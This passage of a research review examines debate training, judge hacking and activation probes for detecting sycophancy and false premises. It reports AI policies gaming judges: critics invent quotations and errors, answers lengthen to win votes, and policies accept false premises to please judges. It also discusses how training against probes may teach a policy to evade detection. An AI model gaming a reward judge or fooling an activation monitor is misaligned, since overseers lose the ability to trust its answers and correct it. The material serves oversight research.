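Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler fixes. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF, led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. After training on only a fifth of the problems, they concluded that ways of convincing the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Yue and Vance found that individual wrong answers, by contrast, mostly appeared only on the questions where the judge had rewarded them. Both results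 make sense if a policy memorises particular falsehoods but learns a persuasive style that works on any question. A policy rewarded for the muscle story might then use the same confident tone on other questions without repeating the story.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To imitate a judge that can't solve the problems alone, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver, trained without a critic, then learned to hack the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra round, training with the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique.

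The extra round made no difference with the normal judge, just as rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' untrained debates. It seems worth adding only when the judge performs poorly. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and solvers replied with accusations and heavy emphasis.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Over training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, with or without a critic. When the researchers told both players to mislead a weakened judge, the solver's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse.

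Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. This probably wouldn't hold for false premises. A judge that can solve two thirds of the mathematics problems will often catch a wrong answer, but when a judge believes that muscle turns into fat, the policy can win more easily by agreeing. The researchers also acknowledge that the test was mild, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

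### Critics who fool the judge

The main results depend on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every round, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge was treating length as a sign of quality. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critiques that went over. They think that hacking by the critic is probably the default outcome of debate training without some limit of this kind.

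A dominant critic harms training by making the solver's rewards uninformative. If correct and wrong solutions both lose all eight votes, training does not favor the correct ones. If correct solutions still get two votes and wrong ones get none, it does, even though the judge rejects most correct solutions.

The 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error. The muscle correction would fit easily, but a critic who needed to explain why a particular kind of advanced lymphoma is treatable, and under what conditions, might have to choose between asserting it without explanation and being penalized for exceeding the limit.

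Even with the limits, the critic didn't stay honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about ambiguities in the problem's wording.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critics misled the judge much more. Wells and colleagues also trained one policy as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. Their solver became more accurate, and it beat a baseline without a critic when the judge was weak. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it approved the solution at first and condemned it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.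 The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy at the start | Mostly within its reach at the start |
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with shortened reasoning |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
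| Last speaker | The critic, or the solver in the longer version | The critic |
| Judge over training | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the easier problems, which left the policy little to learn until Wells and colleagues cut its reasoning short. The looser limit on critiques probably mattered too, given what happened in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs. It's hard to say how much each difference contributed, because no experiment changed them one at a time and Wells and colleagues' published curves came from a single random seed.

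Another reason a critic might behave worse on easy problems is that, if most solutions are correct, it has few real errors to find and can increase its reward only by inventing some. Users' questions create the same incentive to invent false premises, since roughly nine in ten have none.

Leaving the critic untrained would avoid all this, but the evidence on whether that works is mixed. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and did no better than the baseline, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Instead of training, the group generated many solutions and critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes lowered their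 accuracy, and adding a critic countered this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. The group tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, and selection can't show what a policy would carry from one question to the next, so the group may have missed a benefit that appears only in training.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy

A developer choosing a judge needs to know whether it should be as capable as possible or mainly needs to be close to the policy in capability. Kenton and colleagues' results with a weakened judge can't answer this, because weakening a judge also widens the gap between it and the policy.

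In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training two small Qwen models on school-level word problems against eight judges, in 12 pairings and without debate. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge was far ahead of a very small policy, while a 7-billion-parameter judge had a smaller lead over a larger policy. The smaller judge reached Wang's main threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner, though it should have lasted at least as long if the lead were what protected a judge. By the end, the smaller judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had moved 82% of the way from its starting level to 100%, compared with 41% for the larger judge.

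Across all 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. But Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides very little evidence about judges that know less than the policy. Size didn't reliably predict resistance either, as judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely.

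Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest looking at particular errors instead of overall ability. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. They therefore multiply three numbers to get what they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × share that fit the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

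With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time receives about five undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time receives about 0.7. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure always came first, while the pattern the judge accepted at the highest rate came first in only six.

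These patterns were mostly empty or formulaic answers to mathematics problems, and the judge could compare each answer with the correct one. The small policy almost never produced them naturally, so Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to introduce them. Policies agree with false premises without such fine-tuning. If half of a policy's answers to a question accept the premise and the judge approves 90% of those, the same formula gives 115 undeserved rewards per step.

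The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where the judge rejected most of its other answers. An accepted trick therefore stood out and got more weight in training. A judge who marks down corrections might create the same conditions on easy factual questions. One of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons also complicates Wang's result. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. A good judge with one firm misconception may likewise be safe in general but easy to exploit on that subject.

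### From mathematics to false premises

None of these training experiments used false premises. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that reward hacking can produce, but leave testing whether debate reduces sycophancy to future work. They also warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound reasoning when answers have no checkable result.

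Without training for debate, two copies of a policy may both accept the user's false premise and argue about details. Training offers a way around this, because rewarding a critic whenever its opponent loses the judge's vote encourages it to attack the premise if that persuades the judge. But the same reward also encourages it to attack a sound premise or a true correction.

For the truth to win, the true objection has to remove more votes than the false one, by more than the agreeing answer's original lead. Suppose that without a critic, the muscle timeline gets seven of eight votes and the correction gets five. The critic then attacks the timeline by saying that muscle and fat are different tissues, and the correction by saying that anyone who has seen a retired athlete knows better. If each objection removes three votes, the timeline still wins, four to two, and training keeps rewarding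 agreement. If the true objection removes five votes and the false one two, the correction wins, three to two.

In mathematics, the judge can redo the disputed step, which gives true objections an advantage, but it may have no similar way to check a factual premise. Both objections about muscle are short, confidently worded and easy to understand, and the false one may match what the judge already believes.

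Even in mathematics, training a critic to convince a judge of the truth was harder than training it to recognize the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for agreeing with the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. That resistance would be the bigger concern with a judge who holds a misconception.

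A developer could give the judge something to check by requiring critics to quote a reference work and having a program confirm that the quotation is genuine. That would make the task more like Arnesen and colleagues' debates, where training led debaters to quote more. This requirement would work best for premises that a single textbook sentence can confirm or refute, such as the one about muscle. A patient's question about chemotherapy pain after five years may depend on details that no quotation covers, and a critic could still mislead the judge with a genuine quotation.

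## Reading truth from the policy's internal activations

A judge who knows no physiology may find a false objection as convincing as a true one, and a critic can exploit that. But a developer who runs the policy can also examine its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer for every word it processes. The policy doesn't write these to persuade anyone. If it knows that muscle doesn't turn into fat, the developer may be able to detect that knowledge in its activations even while it writes a timeline for the change. A *probe* is a small classifier that a developer trains on activations to predict a property, such as whether a claim is false.

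### Building and testing a probe

The developer starts with statements that someone has already checked, such as "Spiders have eight legs" and "Spiders have six legs". The policy reads each one, and the developer saves the activations from one layer, often at the last word. In a large model this list, *h*, contains several thousand numbers. The probe then computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The term *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the results, and *b* shifts the total. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) then turns the result into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the statement is false. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the policy, until *p* is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.

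Suppose *h* had only two numbers, with *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1. A statement with activations (2, 1) totals 1.5, so *p* = 0.82. One with activations (0.5, 1.5) totals −1, so *p* = 0.27. If the developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only the first. A probe this simple can't work out any physiology, so if it classifies new statements correctly, the policy has probably already worked out the physiology.

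This method is called logistic regression. An even simpler method, *difference in means*, needs no fitting. The developer averages the activations for the false statements, subtracts the average for the true ones, and uses the result as *w*. A statement scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The figures below assume that the scores of true and false premises follow bell curves of equal width, that one premise in ten is false, and that the developer sets the threshold to catch 80% of the false ones.

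| AUROC | Sound premises flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 75% | 11% |
| 0.78 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.88 | 21% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 56% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 82% |

On these assumptions, even Wagner's best result with activations, 0.78, is no more useful to a judge than the optimised prompt on cancer questions.

A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. If most of the false statements in the training data contain the word "never", the probe may learn to detect "never" instead of falsehood. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* examined 14 public safety datasets and found that a classifier given only which words and word pairs occurred predicted the labels with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on every dataset. The study therefore built its own data from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true)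 and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" (false). It also tested the probes on kinds of facts absent from the training data.

For the muscle question, the developer would run a probe while the policy is answering. The probe could score the activations at the end of the user's question, or at the words in the answer that assume the premise. If the score is above the threshold and the answer accepts the premise, a script flags the answer for the judge. An answer that corrects the premise passes even if the score is above the threshold.

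Unlike a knowledge check, reading the policy's activations needs no second conversation in which the policy could repeat the myth. It also takes very little extra compute, because the policy computes the activations anyway. But a probe trained on plain statements has to work on a claim assumed by a question that begins "How long does it take", while the policy is answering as if the claim were true.

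### Falsehood, agreement, or both

A probe that picks out sycophantic answers could be detecting that the claim is false, that the model is agreeing, or that it is agreeing with something it knows to be false. These properties come apart only if the test includes all four combinations of claim and answer:

| What the policy does | Claim is false | Policy agrees | Agrees with a known falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
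| Accepts the muscle story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects the muscle story | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts a true premise | No | Yes | No |
| Disputes a true premise | No | No | No |

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared only the first two rows. In its conversations about facts, a user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, and the user pushes back. The model then either gives in or holds firm, and a probe reads its activations at the end of that reply. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B. But every claim was false, so a probe that detected only agreement, which a judge can already see by reading the answer, could have scored just as well.

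GPT-5-mini also wrote the first correction in each conversation. When the probed model gave in, it was therefore abandoning another model's correction, and it may never have represented the claim as false.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* added the missing comparison with *genuine agreement*, where the user is right and the model says so. Its experiments used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only the items the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activations mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and difference-in-means probes in the middle layers separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97.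 The same pattern appeared in four other models from three families.

So the activations distinguish "yes, 18 − 12 is 5" from "yes, 18 − 12 is 6", although both replies agree with the user. It's less clear that the probe detects deference. The unaltered model almost never agreed with the false claims, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic replies. A reply that repeats "18 − 12 is 5" is also a false statement, so an ordinary truth probe could tell it from agreement with a true claim without detecting anything about the user.

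The study also tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected its agreement with true ones. This is only limited evidence that the direction doesn't increase agreement in general, because the model already agreed with nearly all the true claims and that rate had little room to rise. Harder tests without the knowledge filter provide better evidence, since the behaviours reportedly stayed separable there too.

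In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using some of the same data. In one example, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. They deliberately included genuine agreement, which made up 29% of the honest replies. Their best probe, a difference in means at the last word, had an AUROC of 0.976 on held-out facts of the same kinds and 0.879 on arithmetic, which wasn't in the training data. They warn that these scores "may partly measure the echo", because they didn't test sycophantic against genuine agreement separately.

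Their figures allow a rough check. The AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their shares. A probe that detected only agreement would beat every correction and tie with every genuine agreement, which gives

0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855

The probe's score of 0.976 on held-out facts means it must have separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC of at least 0.92, even if it made no mistakes on the corrections. It therefore detected much more than agreement on that test. If the arithmetic test had the same mix of replies, the probe could have scored 0.879 there while separating the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC of only 0.58, which is not far above chance. It may have done better than that, but the published score can't rule out that it mostly learned to detect agreement.

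*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* removes the echo in another way. In its sycophancy data, the user states a true or a false claim, and the assistant gives the same agreeing reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." Because the replies are identical, the probe has to use the truth of the user's claim. But the assistant never disagrees, so a probe that detected only whether the claim was false, and not whether the assistant agreed with it, would get every label right.

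| Study | Sycophantic replies | Compared with | Simpler property that would also work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues, on facts | Give in on a false claim | Hold firm on a false claim | The reply agrees |
| *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Repeat a false claim | Repeat a true claim | The reply is false |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Repeat a false claim | State the truth, whether or not the user did | The reply is false |
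| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Say yes to a false claim | Say yes to a true claim | The user's claim is false |

None of these comparisons isolates agreement with a known falsehood. A developer may not need one that does, since a script can detect from the text whether an answer accepts the premise. The probe then only has to detect that the premise is false, but it must do so even when the policy is deferring to the user.

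### When the policy defers to the user

Ordinary truth probes do worst on sycophantic lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They then asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions twice, first neutrally and then with a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model switched from its neutral answer to the user's. On these replies, the truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55.

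A probe at 0.55 is nearly useless to a judge, because it would have to flag about three quarters of sound premises to catch 80% of the false ones.

One explanation is that the model represents its own deference differently from an ordinary falsehood. Ying and colleagues support this by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The extra training seems to make the activations for sycophantic lies less similar to those for other falsehoods. Truth probes would then be less reliable on chat models, which are the models developers want to monitor.

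Some of these replies may not have been lies. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, a model that was unsure may reasonably change its mind, and the probe would then be right to classify the new answer as one the model takes to be true. A switched answer doesn't by itself show whether the model gave in or was persuaded, and the study's questions were hard enough for both to happen. Persuasion wouldn't explain why base models did better, but it could account for some of the failure. It also matters for false premises, because a confident user might persuade a policy instead of merely pressuring it.

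Probes can also fail by learning what fits the conversation instead of what is true. When the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, true statements broke the instruction, and the study labelled them as lies. A probe trained on these examples scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it had learned to treat many true statements as lies.

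When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that the activations contain a general truth direction, but that training on one kind of example usually misses it. The direction such a probe finds can mix general truth with whatever else separates the labels in that dataset.

They could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer by comparing the probes' directions:

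similarity = (*w*ₐ · Σ*w*ᵦ) / √[(*w*ₐ · Σ*w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦ · Σ*w*ᵦ)]

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The measure therefore gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But a developer can't use it to predict how well a probe will work on a new kind of falsehood, because the comparison needs a probe trained on that kind of falsehood.

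The practical lesson is to include sycophantic examples in the training data. Even then, coverage on one model may not match coverage on another. Baez and colleagues also trained probes on conversations in which a model gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They tested whether probes for giving in on facts worked on opinions, and the reverse:

| Training → test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
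|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |

On Llama, a probe trained only on factual disputes would miss much of the deference on matters of opinion. Training the probe on half of each dataset brought the AUROC to at least 0.92 on both models. So a developer who changes the policy has to repeat the transfer tests as well as train a new probe.

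Larger models make this work easier. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels each, and measured the error, 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error on a task fell as a power of model size:

error = *A* × *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. For sycophancy in the Qwen2.5 family, *A* was 0.115 and α was 0.411, so each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about a quarter. The formula gives an error of about 0.05 for the 7B model and 0.02 for the 72B model. Truth judgments improved more slowly, by 14% per doubling. Larger models also needed fewer labels to get close to their lowest error:

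| Qwen2.5 model | Labels for an AUROC of 0.90 on truth | Labels for 0.90 on sycophancy | Labels for 0.95 on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Not reached | 3,000 | Not reached |
| 14B | 17,000 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 32B | 9,900 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
| 72B | 2,900 | 780 | 2,200 |

These figures come from a more elaborate probe that reads every layer and every word. The sycophancy data included only facts that a half-billion-parameter model judged correctly, while the truth data also included obscure ones, so the figures don't show that models represent sycophancy more clearly than truth. The low error applies to easy facts, and a weaker judge needs help mostly with harder ones.

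The study also found that, at every size, Qwen2.5's chat versions had lower error on plain true and false statements than its base versions. This is compatible with the results from Ying and colleagues, because further training can make truth easier to read in plain statements while making a probe trained on those statements less reliable when the model defers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, come closest to addressing the muscle question. They expanded SYCON-Bench to about 14,000 examples. In some, the user asks a question containing a subtly false claim, then pushes back four times with increasing force. Others are debates in which the user argues against a position assigned to the model. They tried to predict from the first 5 to 10% of each reply whether the model would endorse the false premise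 or switch to the user's side.

The method first trains a small network, the *encoder*, to compress the activations so far into 128 numbers from which another small network can predict the next set of 128. This favours information that persists across many words, such as the stage of an argument, over details of the latest word. A difference-in-means probe then makes predictions from the compressed numbers. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, these predictions were above chance when the encoder was trained without labels. They were better when it was also trained on labels for sycophancy, and this version beat ordinary probes on both kinds of conversation.

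With an early warning, the developer could stop the reply after a sentence and run a knowledge check on the premise, which could save the judge from reading a bad answer. But every premise in the false-premise set was false, so the experiment tested whether the model would give way, not whether the probe could tell a false premise from a true one. The probe could also use the whole conversation so far, so in later turns it might just detect that the model had already given way once.

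### Labels that a weaker judge can supply

Every probe so far learned from labels, so someone had to know the answers. The labels came from a table of facts in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* and, for sycophantic lies in the study by Ying and colleagues, from the model's own neutral answers. A judge who believes that muscle turns into fat can label the spider statements correctly but will mark the muscle story as true.

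If the judge provides all the labels, the probe faces the same ambiguity that can turn a trained policy into a judge simulator. A linear probe can go wrong in fewer ways than a large policy, since it can't build its own model of what laypeople believe. But a policy trained on human writing may already represent popular belief in its activations, in which case the probe only has to find the weights that read it out.

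The obvious remedy is to train the probe only on easy premises that the judge can check, then apply it to hard ones. There should be enough training data, because a layperson could verify a few thousand simple facts. It is unclear whether a direction that separates true from false claims about spiders also does so for claims about muscle and lymphoma.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test this. They fine-tuned each model to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", so the model had to keep track of both the right answer and Bob's answer. They used twelve sets of questions, including arithmetic, and divided the questions into easier and harder ones.

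They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, where the model's output was truthful and a weak supervisor could have supplied the labels. The important test used hard questions with Bob in the prompt. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's errors, while one that had learned to read the model's knowledge would give the right answer even though the output was wrong.

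"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" measures how much of the AUROC gap between the model's truthful outputs (with Alice) and untruthful outputs (with Bob) a probe closes. Suppose the model's own answers score 0.90 with Alice and 0.30 with Bob. A probe that scores 0.75 with Bob has closed 75% of the gap. The best method closed 89% of the gap overall and 75% on questions harder than its training questions. Probes usually worked best in the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers are more involved in producing Bob's answer.

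This is good evidence that a probe trained on what a weak judge can check may reveal what a policy knows about harder questions. Bob is also a reasonable stand-in for a user with a misconception, since in both cases the context determines whose view the model expresses. But Mallen and colleagues taught their models the errors through fine-tuning, with a single name as the trigger, whereas a sycophantic policy responds to many kinds of wording and may have learned from a judge's rewards to agree. The much weaker results on sycophantic lies suggest that the success with Bob may not carry over to sycophancy.

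A developer could make a probe more likely to work by combining the two findings. The weak judge would write conversations in which a user insists on a claim the judge can check, such as "I'm certain that spiders have six legs". It would include both true and false claims, write replies that agree and replies that disagree with each, and label each conversation by whether the user's claim is true. A probe trained on all four combinations couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement, and its training data would include examples of the policy deferring to a user who is wrong. The training needs only easy facts, but no published experiment seems to have tested such a probe on premises the judge can't check.

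The developer would still need some expert labels to check whether the probe follows popular belief, using the same kind of test as for a judge simulator. A few hundred labels would probably be enough, and providing them would be far less work for physicians than labelling the training data.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The developer writes each question in two versions, for example "Does muscle turn into fat? Yes" and "Does muscle turn into fat? No", and saves the activations for both. Before training a probe on these activations, the developer subtracts the "Yes" group's average from each "Yes" activation, does the same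 for the "No" group, and rescales each group. This is meant to stop the probe from just reading the final word.

A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize that term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards it for giving one version a probability near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and two answers of 0.9 give 1.45. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the trained probe only sorts the answers into two groups. The developer still has to work out which group is true, perhaps from a few easy questions.

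Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. CCS is appealing for a weaker judge because it isn't trained on the judge's opinions, so it can't copy the judge's mistakes.

But *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula, not just truth. For example, a probe could assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is completely confident, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about which answers are true. What CCS finds in practice therefore depends on which properties are prominent in the activations and easy to find in training.

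They showed that this happens in real models. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each example, the method tended to find which word was there. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice about whether a text was positive, and the method often found her opinion instead of the correct answer.

A user's false premise puts the policy in nearly the same situation. Whether the user believes a statement is a yes-or-no property, and this property may well be more prominent than the truth if the user's message is in the context. The developer could remove the message and run CCS on a neutral statement of the premise alone. That would remove the user's opinion, but if the premise is a popular misconception, the activations may still represent the general public's opinion. The developer would also lose the advantage of reading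 the policy's activations while it answers.

Recent work hasn't removed the objection, since sycophancy still interfered with the methods tested in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Ying and colleagues report more encouraging results, which suggest that a broad truth direction exists. But they found it using labels from many kinds of truth, including examples of the deference they wanted to detect. A model may have a general notion of truth despite a failure to transfer, but that doesn't help a method that can't pick it out.

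Limited use of labels seems better than none. A developer could run CCS on premises from many fields, then test the resulting probe on easy premises where the user is wrong and the judge knows it. If its output matches the user's view on these, the developer should discard it. A probe that passes may still not track the truth on harder premises, because it could be tracking an expert's opinion, which also matches the truth on easy ones.

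### When the policy is wrong

Even if the probe follows the policy's view of a premise whatever the user says, that view may depend on the conversation. The probes trained by Ying and colleagues learned to treat "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true within Tolkien's story. A policy asked for a short story about an athlete whose muscle turns into fat may similarly represent the change as true within the story. That would be fine for fiction, but a probe might also give a low score if the policy has adopted a user's mistaken belief about the body in the same way.

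The harder limit is that the policy may be wrong even outside any story. If its training data mostly repeated that advanced lymphoma is never treatable, it may represent that claim as true. The probe will then raise no flag, and neither will a knowledge check, so a judge without medical knowledge can't tell this case from one where the premise is sound. A larger policy will usually have fewer such errors, but the probe can't correct those that remain.

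## Rewarding the policy with a probe's reading

A developer can also put a probe's reading into the reward. Training then makes flagged answers rarer, and the finished policy may correct the user with no probe attached. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the judge's score:

reward = judge's score − λ × probe's score

Suppose the judge scores the muscle timeline 1.3 and the correction 1.0, while a probe for falsehood scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the probe's score, weighted by λ = 0.5, gives the timeline a reward of 0.85 and the correction 0.95. The correction now gets the higher reward, even though the judge still cannot check the physiology.

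But training will reward anything that lowers the probe's score. The policy might stop accepting the premise, or it might find a version of the timeline that the probe misses. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, mention that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". The worry is that the misbehaviour will continue and the probe will no longer detect it.

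### What training can change

A policy can lower the penalty by writing a different answer or by computing different activations for the same answer. If the developer treats the probe's score as a fixed number for each finished answer, training only makes low-scoring answers more common. If *gradients* pass through the probe, training also computes how each weight in the policy affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. The policy could then write the same muscle timeline, word for word, with activations that the probe classifies as true.

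It also matters which model the activations come from:

| Model that the probe reads | Gradients through the probe | Whose knowledge the probe can use | What training can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No | The judge's | The answers |
| Frozen copy of the original policy | No | The policy's, as it was before training | The answers |
| Policy in training | No | The policy's current knowledge | The answers, with some change in the activations as a side effect |
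| Policy in training | Yes | The policy's current knowledge | The answers, and directly the activations behind the score |

### A probe on the reward model

In an early test of such a penalty, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a probe on a reward model's activations as it processed answers labelled sycophantic or not. They subtracted the probe's score, scaled by λ, from the reward, choosing λ so that across answers to the same prompt the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

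They then asked a chatbot for feedback on each of 300 poems three times, once neutrally, once after saying that the user really liked the poem, and once after saying that the user really disliked it. A sycophantic model praises a poem more when the user likes it and less when the user dislikes it. When they picked the best of up to 32 answers by the original reward, this gap in praise widened as the number of answers grew, but it narrowed when the reward included the penalty.

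Picking among finished answers is a mild test of the probe, because the policy isn't trained on the rewards and so can't learn to exploit the probe's weaknesses. The bigger problem for false premises is that a reward model is itself a judge. If it doesn't represent the muscle story as false, a probe on its activations can't detect the falsehood. The probe could still detect eagerness to please, but penalizing that would also lower the scores of answers that rightly accept a true premise.

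### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a policy on a signal derived from its own activations. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background says that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

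The set-up assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't recognise the lie, and expensive labellers always recognise lies. The developer uses expensive labels for 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The detector then screens the remaining answers and sends any suspected lie to an expensive labeller. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, the truth gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1.

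Cundy and Gleave used the Bradley–Terry model to simulate the labellers' choices from these rewards. The simulated labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. The developer runs the detector only on the original model and only during labelling, so no gradients pass through it.

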